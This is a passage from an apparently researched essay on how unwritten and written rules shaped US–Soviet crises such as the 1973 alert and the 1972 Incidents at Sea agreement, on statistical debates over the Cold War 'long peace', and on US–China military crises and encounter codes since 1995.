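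On the morning of 25 October, an intercepted message seemed to show that Soviet troops were heading to Cairo. Dobrynin assured Kissinger that they were only a few observers. Dobrynin's *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger* (1974) includes Brezhnev's reply, which still disputed that Israel had stopped fighting but offered observers instead of troops. Nixon's *Hotline Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev* refused even observers unless they worked under the United Nations. It explained the alert by quoting Brezhnev's sentence about unilateral steps.

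Washington also made a concession, urging Israel to let food and water through to the Third Army. The ceasefire finally held, and a UN force moved in to monitor it. Brezhnev got the end to the Israeli advance that he and Kissinger had agreed on in Moscow, though not the joint expedition he had proposed.

The Pentagon's history suggests that there was little for the alert to prevent. It says that Brezhnev added the threat himself as a bluff, that the Soviet Union had made no serious plans to intervene, and that Soviet leaders barely understood Watergate. The historian Sergey Radchenko's account is more worrying. In an article summarised by Daily Alert, he writes that Brezhnev asked the Politburo to consider other steps, such as stationing a naval force off Tel Aviv. Even so, Brezhnev seems to have been looking for ways to press Israel without sending an army. Kissinger could not have known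 this, but he did know that he had encouraged Israel to keep fighting. He could have pressed Israel harder to stop before he helped put American nuclear forces on alert.

After supplying weapons for two weeks, both governments treated the arrival of troops as the real danger. Kissinger told Haig that the United States should send soldiers only if Soviet soldiers had already landed in Egypt. Later that night he suggested responding to a Soviet landing by telling Israel to attack the Third Army, and Moorer warned that this would give the Soviets an excuse to intervene. One would expect such caution under a rule against direct combat, but fear of nuclear war could have produced it without any rule.

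### The written principles

By October 1973 the superpowers had written rules that should have covered this case. Nixon and Brezhnev had signed the Basic Principles of Relations at the Moscow summit in May 1972, promising to base relations on "peaceful coexistence", to avoid military confrontations, and not to seek advantage at each other's expense. In June 1973 they signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which required urgent consultations if a risk of nuclear conflict appeared. Its text, in the Richard Nixon Foundation's *Summit II, 1973*, expressly builds on the Basic Principles.

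The political scientist Alexander George called the Basic Principles a "pseudo agreement" because the two sides had agreed on the wording but not on what it meant. To Soviet officials, peaceful coexistence meant lower tension between governments while the struggle between social systems went on, so Moscow could still arm revolutionary movements. Nixon had wanted to rule this out. He told Kissinger to insist on a single standard, because he would not accept a Soviet right to support such movements while the Brezhnev Doctrine protected communist governments.

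Kissinger ignored this instruction. According to Larson, Kissinger negotiated the text by himself, without telling the State Department, whose experts might have warned him about the Soviet terms. He had offered six principles in March. In April Brezhnev handed him twelve, and Kissinger and an aide wrote a counter-draft overnight. The Vietnam War had weakened his position, since he was grateful that Moscow was going ahead with the summit despite the bombing. The two governments set up no procedure for applying the principles and never met to discuss what the words meant. Larson thinks both leaders may have preferred this, because each could then read the text as he wished.

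Parts of the text were hard to reconcile. The third principle gave the two powers a special responsibility for preventing international tension, but in the eleventh they made no claim to "any special rights or advantages in world affairs" (The American Presidency Project, 1972). Brezhnev wanted an equal role in the Middle East, and his letter of 24 October appealed to an understanding that the two powers would "act jointly". Kissinger did not think the principles entitled Moscow to that role, and he was trying to draw Egypt away from the Soviet Union.

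After the war each side could plausibly accuse the other of breaking the code. Some American conservatives said Moscow should have warned Washington of the attack, though Kissinger thought it unrealistic to expect the Soviets to reveal an ally's plans. The United States had promised to refrain from threats of force and to consult urgently. Its decision to put its nuclear forces on alert six hours before it answered Brezhnev's letter is hard to reconcile with either promise. American officials had also worried about the 1973 agreement. A document from the Office of the Historian cautions Moscow against unilateral actions that might lead to "differences regarding the meaning and purpose of this agreement".

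Clearer wording might not have helped much. Larson accepts George's description but argues that the Soviet Union would probably have sent arms and advisers to Africa even if the principles had plainly forbidden it. Neither government wanted to stop competing, so a precise text would probably have led to open violations or no agreement. The clients also had their own plans. Sadat rejected a ceasefire that Kissinger proposed on 12 and 13 October, although Meir accepted it and, according to Dobrynin, Moscow fully supported it. The vague promises still did some harm, because they led many Americans to expect Soviet restraint and then to feel cheated.

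### Rules for ships

At the same summit the two navies signed the much more modest Incidents at Sea agreement. The Soviet Navy had grown quickly after the Cuban crisis and had begun to operate wherever American fleets did. Ships bumped each other and aircraft passed dangerously close. The historian David Winkler, cited in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea*, attributes the rise in such incidents to the Soviet expansion. In May 1967 Soviet warships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. The reference entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* highlights two serious collisions between Soviet warships and American destroyers, in April 1970 and October 1971.

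Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and Moscow accepted in November 1970. Naval officers negotiated out of public view, in two sessions of nine days each. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the main rules required captains to stay out of the other side's formations, avoid manoeuvres in busy sea lanes and take steps to avoid collisions. Ships on surveillance also had to keep a safe distance from the ships they were watching.

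The agreement also required ships manoeuvring near each other to signal their intentions with recognised signals. It banned mock attacks and shining searchlights on the bridges of the other side's ships. Such rules might have made the crew of the submarine B-59 less frightened in 1962.

Naval attachés passed on complaints during the year, and delegations from the two navies met annually to review them. The arrangement came under strain in spring 1980, soon after the invasion of Afghanistan. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) describes how the United States sent the *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The United States counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more before the end of the month. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review.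 But American officers could say which rule each Soviet ship or aircraft had broken and when, and they could complain to a Soviet admiral in Washington. The promise not to seek advantage would not have allowed such specific complaints.

Larson's wider study of Soviet and American declarations helps explain the difference. She finds that promises of specific actions built confidence when each side could see whether the other was keeping them. She quotes Kennan's advice to prefer "strictly specific agreements which left aside all questions of motive". A captain could see whether a Soviet destroyer was keeping clear of his bow without knowing why it was following him. Both navies also stood to lose ships and men in a collision, and a captain who ignored the rules could expect the other side to ignore them too.

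The code was easier to keep partly because it required less. It let the navies keep shadowing each other and did not settle the disputes that had brought them to the same waters. A similar code for arms deliveries would have had to limit the competition itself, which neither government wanted.

On 12 February 1988 the American warships *Yorktown* and *Caron* sailed into Black Sea waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. Washington said they were exercising the right of innocent passage, under which foreign ships may cross a country's coastal waters peacefully. Moscow did not accept that warships had this right there, and two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the American ones, causing minor damage. The 1972 agreement could not settle the dispute because it covered only seamanship outside territorial waters, and the two governments disagreed about warships' legal rights inside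 them.

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with the legal question separately, in a joint interpretation of September 1989 that recognised innocent passage for warships. That June they had also signed the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1989), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, in another attempt to reduce incidents between their armed forces.

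Eleven other NATO members made their own agreements with Moscow on incidents at sea, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. The American agreement remained in effect after the Soviet Union collapsed. In July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, the U.S. Navy reported that American and Russian delegations had met in Moscow for the annual review, which covers Russian interceptions of American aircraft and encounters between ships.

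## Whether the rules kept the peace

Naval officers could count collisions to judge whether the 1972 agreement was working. Nobody can count the wars that the unspoken rules prevented. To credit the rules with the long peace, one has to accept three claims:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union had real occasions to go to war.
2. On those occasions, the rules affected what their leaders chose to do.
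3. Without the rules, war would have been materially likelier.

The Korean and Cuban cases give fair support to the claim that the rules affected choices. Washington kept quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea when it could have exposed them, and Moscow withdrew a submarine tender from Cienfuegos after Kissinger protested. The weakest claim is that war would have been more likely without the rules, because no one can observe a Cold War with the same leaders and weapons but no shared limits. Under each rival explanation of the peace, that Cold War might have stayed peaceful too.

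### How close the two powers came to war

Gaddis listed fifteen crises, from Iran in 1946 to the Soviet attack on a Korean airliner in 1983, and believed that almost any other pair of rivals would sooner or later have gone to war over crises like these.

In *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (2020), the political scientist John Mueller argues that major war had lost its appeal long before the Cold War. Until 1914, serious writers in Europe and North America often praised war as noble and cleansing, and after 1918 hardly any did. Mueller treats Hitler as the one European leader who still wanted a great war. Soviet leaders had just survived the Second World War, and their theory of history led them to expect victory without another. He quotes the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found in the archives that "all Warsaw Pact scenarios presumed a war started by NATO". Mueller sees international norms as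 more a consequence of peace than a cause.

Mueller acknowledges that American deterrence could explain why the archives contain no plans for an unprovoked attack, but he replies that anyone who thinks so has to show that Soviet leaders were ever willing to risk another catastrophe. That is fair, but his argument has two weaknesses. By his own account, one determined leader was enough to start a world war despite everyone else's aversion. And the lack of an attack plan is weak evidence about wars that nobody plans. In Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, the danger was that shooting would start as each side tried to make the other back down, and unspoken rules could help in such situations.

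Geography also made war less likely than Gaddis's list suggests. The E-International Relations essay cites Diehl's study of international disputes between 1816 and 1980, in which a quarter of "contiguous" disputes escalated to war but only 2 per cent of the others did. Most of the superpowers' quarrels were about land far from at least one of them. But their armies faced each other in Germany, so distance cannot explain why nobody fired at Checkpoint Charlie.

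### Bipolarity and the bomb

Realists, who explain war mainly by the distribution of power among states, have a different account of the peace. John Mearsheimer's *Why We Will Soon Miss The Cold War* (1990) gives three causes: Europe had only two dominant powers, they were roughly equal in military strength, and both had large nuclear arsenals.

His argument about bipolarity, the division of power between two dominant states, rests partly on counting. Two great powers form one pair that could fight, while five, as in Europe in 1914, form ten. With many powers, leaders can also misjudge who will join a war. Germany was unsure in 1914 that Britain would oppose it, and in 1939 it hoped that Britain and France would stand aside while it conquered Poland. Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist, likewise argues that when there are more than two great powers, each relies partly on allies for its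 security.

Mearsheimer thinks nuclear weapons also help keep the peace by making it obvious how destructive a war would be and by making conquest very difficult. He thinks they also make two powers nearly equal, even if one has many more warheads, as long as each can destroy the other after being attacked.

He admits that no study has conclusively shown bipolar systems to be safer and that his case rests mainly on deduction. Earlier bipolar rivalries, such as those between Athens and Sparta and between Rome and Carthage, led to war. In *The long peace, the end of the cold war*, Richard Ned Lebow (1994) criticises realism for treating the structure of the international system as decisive. According to the E-International Relations essay, he argues that the tensest years, including the first Berlin crisis and the Korean War, came before the Soviet Union was as powerful as the United States.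 According to American estimates from the late 1940s, the Red Army was too badly equipped and supplied to sustain a major offensive in Western Europe. In another article, Lebow notes that the realist Hans Morgenthau dated bipolarity to the mid-1950s at the earliest. If that is right, bipolarity cannot explain why the superpowers avoided war in 1948 or 1950.

Bipolarity ended when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the two nuclear arsenals remained. Washington and Moscow still did not go to war, even after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the United States armed the Ukrainians. This suggests that bipolarity was not necessary for the peace, although the rivalry was also less intense for most of that time.

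Nuclear deterrence is a stronger rival explanation for the peace. Gaddis, the historian who listed the rules, thought deterrence had done more than anything else to make leaders cautious. But it explains the early years less well. According to an estimate in the E-International Relations essay, the Soviet Union had no means of delivering an atomic bomb until 1957. Fear of Soviet bombs cannot have kept American convoys off the road to Berlin in 1948, because the Soviet Union did not yet have any. Weariness after the Second World War and the weakness of American ground forces probably mattered more.

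Lebow's own explanation relies more on American and Soviet leaders gradually becoming convinced that the other side was as anxious as they were to avoid war. This is close to the argument for unspoken rules, but mutual reassurance could have lowered the risk of war without any agreed line in Korea or Berlin.

### Separating the rules from fear

Fear of nuclear war may have produced both the rules and the peace. A driver who is afraid of crashing will both signal at every turn and drive slowly, so his safe arrival doesn't show whether the signalling helped. But in Schelling's account fear and rules work together, because fear makes rivals want to stop and a shared limit gives them a place to stop. Without the rules, two frightened governments might still have clashed.

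Restraint when nuclear war was unlikely is one of several kinds of evidence that can help separate the effect of rules from the effect of fear. A government that feared only a nuclear war would have little reason to give up small advantages that were unlikely to cause one. Moscow's retreat from Cienfuegos fits a rule better than simple fear, because neither government was close to fighting.

The acts that leaders reacted to are also evidence. If fear alone guided them, they should have reacted most strongly to whatever hurt them most. If they followed rules, they should have reacted to particular kinds of act, even when other acts did more damage. Soviet weapons killed Americans throughout the Vietnam War, and Washington accepted the deliveries as part of the contest, but it put its forces on alert in 1973 at the mere prospect of Soviet troops in Egypt. This evidence favours the rules only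 slightly, because sending troops was also more likely than supplying weapons to start a nuclear war, so fear could explain the difference.

Private records can be more revealing. Officials who were following a rule would probably have talked about what the other side expected of them, or what it would do in return. In October 1956 American officials talked mostly about the danger of a general war, so fear seems to explain their restraint over Hungary. In August 1970 Vorontsov presented Soviet restraint over Cuba as one half of a bargain, which fits better with following a rule.

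Other pairs of rivals have fought each other when both sides had nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999. Both conflicts stayed limited, which suggests that nuclear weapons can prevent a large war without preventing a small one. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided even a small open war. Their rules may be part of the reason, but so may the fact that they had no disputed land border, unlike the other two pairs.

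The most useful evidence comes from moments when fear was high but the two sides had no shared signal. Kennedy and Khrushchev were badly frightened on 27 October 1962, but their fear did not help the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 understand what the American charges meant.

Yet B-59 did not fire, and no war followed. Soviet and American pilots broke the rule against direct combat over Korea for more than two years, and that did not start a general war either. These cases show that a missing or broken rule could create danger, but that the peace could survive it. The rules probably made a frightened government less likely to cross the other's limits by accident, but fear did more than the rules to make both governments want to stop.

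### What fifteen crises can tell us

Luck could also account for much of the peace, and the near misses of 1962 make this hard to dismiss. An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to separate luck from the effect of the rules. Suppose that each of Gaddis's fifteen crises carried a 10 per cent chance of war without the rules and a 5 per cent chance with them, and that the outcome of one crisis did not affect the next. The chance of avoiding war in all fifteen would be about 21 per cent without the rules and 46 per cent with them.

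In this example the rules more than double the chance of peace, but the fact that peace lasted is still weak evidence that they worked. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the rules had this effect or none should end up about 69 per cent confident that they had it. That leaves a 31 per cent chance that the two powers had no useful rules and were lucky. Because the Cold War happened only once, the absence of war can't provide much more evidence, and the case for the rules has to come from how leaders behaved in particular crises.

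### Whether such a peace is rare

A long peace between great powers is more puzzling if such periods are rare. Based on the past five centuries, the political scientist Jack Levy estimated that the chance of no great-power war from 1945 to 1989 was about one in two hundred. Randolph Siverson and Michael Ward quote this figure in *The Long Peace: A Reconsideration* (2002) but dispute that the peace was exceptional.

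The estimate depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. If wars begin at random at a constant average rate, Levy's figure of 0.5 per cent implies a great-power war about every eight years. Siverson and Ward list only nine between 1816 and 1945, or about one every fourteen years. At that rate, the chance of 44 years without one is nearly 5 per cent, which is still low but almost ten times Levy's figure.

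Siverson and Ward dated the long peace from the Berlin dispute of 1947 to the fall of the Wall in 1989, a span of 42 years. They then counted how many overlapping runs of 42 consecutive peaceful years each pair of major powers had between 1816 and 2000. The United States and Britain, for example, were at peace for 103 years after the United States became a major power in 1898, which gave them 62 runs. All the pairs together had 2,660 years of peace and 881 runs. Siverson and Ward concluded that slightly more than 30 per cent of the major powers' joint experience of peace fell in consecutive 42-year periods.

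Their total mistakenly includes 40 such runs for Britain and Japan between 1991 and 2000, a period too short to contain even one. Removing them lowers the share only from 33 to 32 per cent.

The choice of countries makes much more difference. If we count only the United States and the Soviet Union, the peace hardly looks surprising, because by Siverson and Ward's account Washington and Moscow had not fought a war with each other since the United States was founded. If we count all the major powers, the peace looks rarer, because some of them, such as France and Germany, had often fought each other. But then we must also count China. The Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on wars, classes China as a major power from 1950, the year it began fighting American troops in Korea, where British and French forces also fought.

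If Korea counts as a war between major powers, the long peace began only in 1953. Siverson and Ward recalculated with a 33-year period, although 1953 to 1989 is 36 years, and the share rose to 43 per cent. It rose to just over one half when they also included years in which a country had temporarily lost its major-power status, as France did under German occupation.

These percentages contradict Levy's 0.005 less directly than they seem to, because Levy asked how likely it was that no great powers would fight each other, while Siverson and Ward asked how common long periods of peace were within single pairs. A group of five powers has ten pairs, and a war between any two powers ends the group's peace. Siverson and Ward's method also counts a 103-year peace 62 times and a 41-year peace not at all, and it leaves the years of war out of the total. Their baseline includes the Cold War itself,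 since the American and Soviet pair supplied 38 of the runs. Siverson and Ward probably made the long peace look more ordinary than it was.

Their count of pairs is more persuasive. From 1871 to 1913 there were on average 19.9 pairs of major powers in any year, compared with 11.8 from 1947 to 2000. The earlier period had many more opportunities for war, yet each period had only one, the Russo-Japanese War in the earlier and the Korean War in the later. By this measure the earlier peace was more remarkable. It still ended in the First World War, so forty quiet years do not guarantee that peace will last.

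### Large wars since 1945

Statisticians have asked more broadly whether large wars between any states have become less common since 1945. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) covers 95 wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Most were small and a few were enormous. When sizes vary this much, long stretches without a large war can occur by chance.

Clauset tested this by simulating histories in which the underlying risk never changed. He kept each war's actual starting date but drew its size at random from the historical record. He defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Only five such wars began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with one every 6.2 years between 1823 and 1939. Yet about 62 per cent of his simulated histories contained a period of 64 years or more that was at least as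 quiet. He calculated that the pattern would have to continue for another hundred years before one could confidently tell it from chance.

This does not prove that nothing changed. Clauset notes that his sample contains few large wars, which makes a change hard to detect. He told Nautilus that a model with information about who fought, where and why might need less time to detect one. His data also combine every region, so more wars in Asia, Africa and the Middle East could hide a decline in wars between the main European powers. And a test of all large wars reveals little about one pair of countries that never openly fought.

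Other researchers do find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the sizes of all the wars and found that 1950 was the most likely turning point towards less deadly ones. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Brennen Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) detected changes around the 1830s, 1910, 1950 and 1994.

If the change came in 1950, it preceded most of the rules, including the Berlin settlement, the Cuba understanding and the tolerance of satellites. Nuclear weapons or revulsion at the Second World War would then be more likely causes than the rules. But Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Almost all the rules were in place by the end of that war, so we cannot tell from the statistics whether they came before or after the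 change.

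## US–China crises since 1995

American and Chinese troops fought each other in the Korean War. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* counts nine major political-military crises between the two countries since the Chinese communists took power in 1949. Six confrontations since 1995 ended without combat but did not settle the disputes over American spying near China's coast and over Taiwan. The Nationalists set up their government on Taiwan after losing the civil war, and Beijing claims the island as part of China.

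### Missiles near Taiwan, 1995–96

When Washington recognised the government in Beijing in 1979, it ended official relations with Taiwan. Beijing took this to mean that Taiwan's leaders would not visit the United States. In 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, wanted to speak at Cornell, his old university. American officials assured Beijing that he would not get a visa, but Congress voted overwhelmingly in his favour and President Bill Clinton gave way. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a 2026 manual for American officials by the China specialist Michael Swaine, uses this reversal as an example of how domestic politics can start a crisis.

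China responded with missile tests and exercises that summer. In March 1996, just before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, it fired missiles into the sea near the island's two main ports. The two governments were still talking, and a senior Chinese official, Liu Huaqiu, was in Washington when the March tests began. Defense Secretary William Perry warned him of grave consequences if missiles hit Taiwan. Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, but they stayed out of the Taiwan Strait.

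Both sides chose limited means: China aimed its missiles at water, and the American ships kept their distance. They also reached a compromise on visits, and for at least the next 25 years Taiwan's presidents stopped in the United States only on their way to other countries. But *Avoiding the Abyss* argues that the crisis also contributed to China's later military build-up, so an American president who sent carriers today would be taking a much greater risk.

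### The embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office and had the wrong address. The dispute was about whether the Americans had done it on purpose, since nobody claimed a right to bomb embassies.

Clinton apologised publicly and tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take his call for a week. The two countries had set up a direct line between their presidents only the year before. Meanwhile, crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, and the Chinese government suspended military contacts.

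The United States and China settled part of their dispute over the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade through payments. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the embassy building, and China paid almost $2.9 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings. Many Chinese never believed that the bombing was an accident. Beijing later resumed military contacts with the United States, but it had shown that it would break them off to express anger.

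### The collision off Hainan

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3, a propeller plane that records radar and radio signals, collided with a Chinese fighter about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 landed 26 minutes later at Lingshui, a Chinese naval airfield on Hainan, and China detained its crew of 24 for eleven days. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) gives an almost hour-by-hour account of the dispute.

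China's Foreign Ministry said that the American plane "suddenly turned" into the fighter. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, found this implausible. He compared the EP-3 to a Boeing 737 flying straight and level at 300 knots, about half the fighter's speed. In the preceding months, American officials had protested about dangerous Chinese flying. After the collision, they released photographs to show that Wang had flown as close as ten feet to American planes and had once held up his email address on a piece of paper. The Congressional Research Service concluded that he had probably misjudged a close pass. Its evidence came mostly from the American side, but the earlier protests make its conclusion more convincing. According to CPTV's *25 years ago today, a mid-air collision sparked an 11-day U.S.-China standoff* (2026), the two countries still give very different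 accounts.

For the first two days, American officials struggled to get any answer from Beijing. An American diplomat's recollections in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) describe Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoning to ask how best to approach the Chinese government while nobody in Washington knew the crew's condition. Blair said that Chinese officials did not notify the Americans but confirmed that the crew was safe when American representatives contacted them. Beijing made its first public announcement about thirteen hours after the collision. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage later said that China had at first failed to respond to high-level American approaches. An American general saw the crew around midnight on 3 April, more than sixty hours after they landed.

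American officials tend to regard such silence as hostile. In his manual, Swaine argues instead that Chinese leaders do not reply until they have agreed on what caused the crisis, what line to take and how they want it to end. He bases this on past crises and more than fifteen years of simulations with Chinese participants. In 2001 they probably also had poor information, because the military and civilian agencies shared little and subordinates were slow to report bad news.

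If he is right, American pressure for a quick answer may have made things worse. On 2 April President George W. Bush publicly complained about the lack of a "timely Chinese response". The next day Jiang made his first public statements, demanding that the United States take full responsibility and stop reconnaissance flights along China's coast. According to the manual, an early push for talks between presidents can force China's leader into a rigid position, because he has to defend his standing as a nationalist before his government has settled on a policy.

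### "Very sorry"

Washington would not accept Jiang's demand for an end to the flights. The Chinese government also demanded an apology, but the two sides could bargain over its wording. The Foreign Ministry used the word *daoqian*, a formal apology that implies fault. On 4 April Powell said he regretted the pilot's death, and he sent Vice Premier Qian Qichen a letter that the Congressional Research Service calls an apparent turning point. Bush also expressed regret the next day, and Jiang began to emphasise the wider relationship.

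On 11 April the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, gave the Chinese foreign minister a letter that used the words "very sorry" twice, first to the Chinese people and Wang's family for their loss, and then for the American plane's entering Chinese airspace and landing without verbal clearance. The second statement conceded fairly little, because the lawyer Frederic Kirgis (2001), in *United States Reconnaisance Aircraft Collision with Chinese Jet*, had already noted on 2 April that the pilot had apparently not obtained verbal permission. The letter did not apologise for the reconnaissance flight or accept blame for the collision.

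Chinese state media translated the key phrase as *shenbiao qianyi*, an expression of deep regret or apology that stops short of *daoqian*. This let Beijing tell its public that the Americans had apologised while Washington denied it at home. The crew left China the next day. The letter also promised a meeting on how to avoid further collisions and acknowledged that China would raise the reconnaissance flights there.

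The two governments then argued over the aircraft, which was flown home disassembled on a Russian transport plane in July. China asked for $1 million to cover its costs and refused an American offer of $34,567. American planes had already resumed flights near China in May, and Chinese fighters continued to intercept them. China had released the crew because the letter let each government keep its position on the flights, so the letter could not establish a rule about them.

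### Codes for ships and aircraft

During the standoff the Pentagon suggested discussing the collision under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two countries' defence chiefs had signed in January 1998. According to UDN's *與川習會同時 美中舉行海上軍事安全磋商* (2026), the agreement was the two militaries' first confidence-building measure (a step that reduces misreading without limiting arms). It set up working groups and an annual meeting of senior officers. Unlike the US–Soviet naval code of 1972, it gave captains and pilots no rules to follow.

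The next serious encounter came in March 2009, when five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. The ship was towing sonar equipment used to track submarines, and China had a submarine base on the island. Some of the Chinese vessels came within 25 feet, dropped wood in the ship's path and tried to snag the sonar with poles, while the American crew sprayed one of them with fire hoses. The two governments exchanged protests, and the United States sent a destroyer to escort the ship when it resumed work.

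Several of the Chinese vessels were fishing boats or belonged to civilian agencies. According to Swaine's manual, Chinese officials consider coast guard and militia vessels less provocative than warships, while Americans pay more attention to what a vessel does. Beijing may therefore have thought it was showing restraint when the crew of the *Impeccable* saw only a dangerous attempt to drive them away.

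The legal dispute was the same as in 2001. Both incidents took place in China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it controls fishing, drilling and other uses of natural resources. China claims that foreign militaries may not spy on it from there. The United States says that a coastal country's rights in the zone concern resources, and that foreign ships and planes are free to pass through and watch.

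In November 2014 the two governments announced two memoranda that went further than the 1998 agreement. In the first, each promised to notify the other of major military activities. The second set rules for ships that met at sea, and an annex added rules for aircraft the following year. Under the rules, crews should communicate early, keep a safe distance and avoid threatening manoeuvres. Neither memorandum is legally binding or specifies whether surveillance in the economic zone is allowed. The two militaries still review the encounter rules every year, most recently in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

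Dangerous encounters surged despite the codes. The US Department of Defense's *2023 CMPR Fact Sheet* reports more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, or about one every four days. Assistant Secretary of Defense Ely Ratner said this was more than in the previous decade, the 315th Airlift Wing reported. According to ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion*, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait on 3 June 2023.

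The count of intercepts is hard to interpret. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the exact test for a risky intercept is classified, although the Pentagon says it has applied the test consistently. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Admiral John Aquilino, then the American commander in the Pacific, said not all 180 encounters were unsafe and unprofessional. The Pentagon's figure also doesn't include the number of reconnaissance flights, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from more American flying. But Aquilino complained that a fighter flew fifteen feet from an American wing for 45 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 rules. Ratner described the intercepts as part of a "centralized and concerted campaign". If he is right, better training for Chinese pilots would do little good, because they were carrying out a policy.

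### Pelosi's visit and the suspended channels

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi became the first Speaker of the House of Representatives to visit Taiwan since Newt Gingrich in 1997. Washington said that Congress was independent and that US policy had not changed. Beijing thought the visit gave Taiwan official recognition that the United States had agreed to withhold. President Xi Jinping had warned President Joe Biden about Taiwan by telephone a few days earlier, so the crisis did not come from a failure to communicate.

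China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, some of them over the island, and held exercises on several sides of it. The United States kept an aircraft carrier in the region, sent no ships into the strait during the exercises, and postponed a routine test of a long-range missile. Both sides avoided a clash, but an older limit broke down.

An informal median line dating from the 1950s runs down the Taiwan Strait. For decades Chinese and Taiwanese military aircraft mostly stayed on their own sides of it, though Beijing never formally accepted it. It was the kind of visible line that Schelling had in mind. Chinese planes began to cross it more often in 2020, when Beijing's foreign ministry said there was no such line. After Pelosi's visit they crossed it routinely. Taiwan protested but did not fire on them, so the rule collapsed without a battle.

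Beijing also punished Washington by cancelling talks. On 5 August it called off planned conversations between theatre commanders (the senior officers who run operations in each region), defence policy talks and maritime consultations. It suspended the military hotline as well, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to restore the hotline, but they rarely used it.

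Suspending military contacts lets Beijing send a signal with little loss to itself, because Washington usually wants the contacts more. It is also much safer than firing missiles, but it removes a way to explain accidents just when they become more likely. Pelosi's visit to Taiwan cannot explain all of China's refusals to talk. Aquilino said in October 2023 that he had been asking to speak to two Chinese theatre commanders for two and a half years without success, so the refusals began in the spring of 2021, more than a year before the visit.

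### The balloon

In late January and early February 2023, a large Chinese balloon crossed Alaska, Canada and the continental United States. Beijing said it was a weather research balloon that had strayed off course, and expressed regret. Washington called it a spy balloon, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. An American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina on 4 February.

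Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on the day of the shootdown, but China declined the call. It later said that the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for talking. The Biden administration rescheduled Blinken's trip for June.

The rule about airspace was clearer than the rules about Taiwan or the economic zone. China offered an excuse rather than claiming a right to fly over the United States, which suggests that it knew it had crossed a recognised line. Washington had at first offered a similar excuse for its U-2 in 1960. China protested against the use of force but did not retaliate militarily.

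### Safer encounters or fewer encounters

American officials mostly want rules that make encounters safe. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) said the maritime talks in May 2026 aimed to reduce unsafe and unprofessional encounters. AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security* reported that when the two militaries met in April 2025, the Chinese side complained about American reconnaissance, surveys and intensive drills around China. After the May 2026 talks, China endorsed professional conduct by front-line troops but still opposed "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026).

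In *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, the retired Chinese officer Zhou Bo calls the two countries' disagreement over dangerous encounters a Catch-22. For more than two decades, he writes, the Americans wanted to discuss how to avoid such encounters, and the Chinese replied that the encounters in Chinese waters should stop. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese answered, "You are safest when you stay away." Zhou thinks the two countries need the kind of professional conduct and verifiable agreements that Washington and Moscow had.

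China has reasons to object to a code for safe interceptions. A code would make it easier for the United States to keep flying, and it might look like Chinese permission to do so. The danger of interceptions also helps deter the flights. Swaine's manual describes an argument within the Chinese military that it is useful to keep Washington uncertain, much as Moscow once gained from refusing to discuss limits on nuclear war. But Beijing also bears some of the danger, as Wang's death showed.

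The American view also has problems. Officials who discuss only how pilots should behave are treating the flights as settled, but China objects to the flights themselves. The manual reports that Chinese negotiators have resisted working on crisis management, the handling of a crisis once it starts, unless the talks also address American policies that they believe cause crises. American negotiators accept that prevention matters but do not want to get stuck in arguments over basic policy. Swaine proposes two connected sets of talks, one on policy and one on crisis management. This could separate the topics, though Chinese officials might still refuse to make progress on crisis management until they won concessions on policy.

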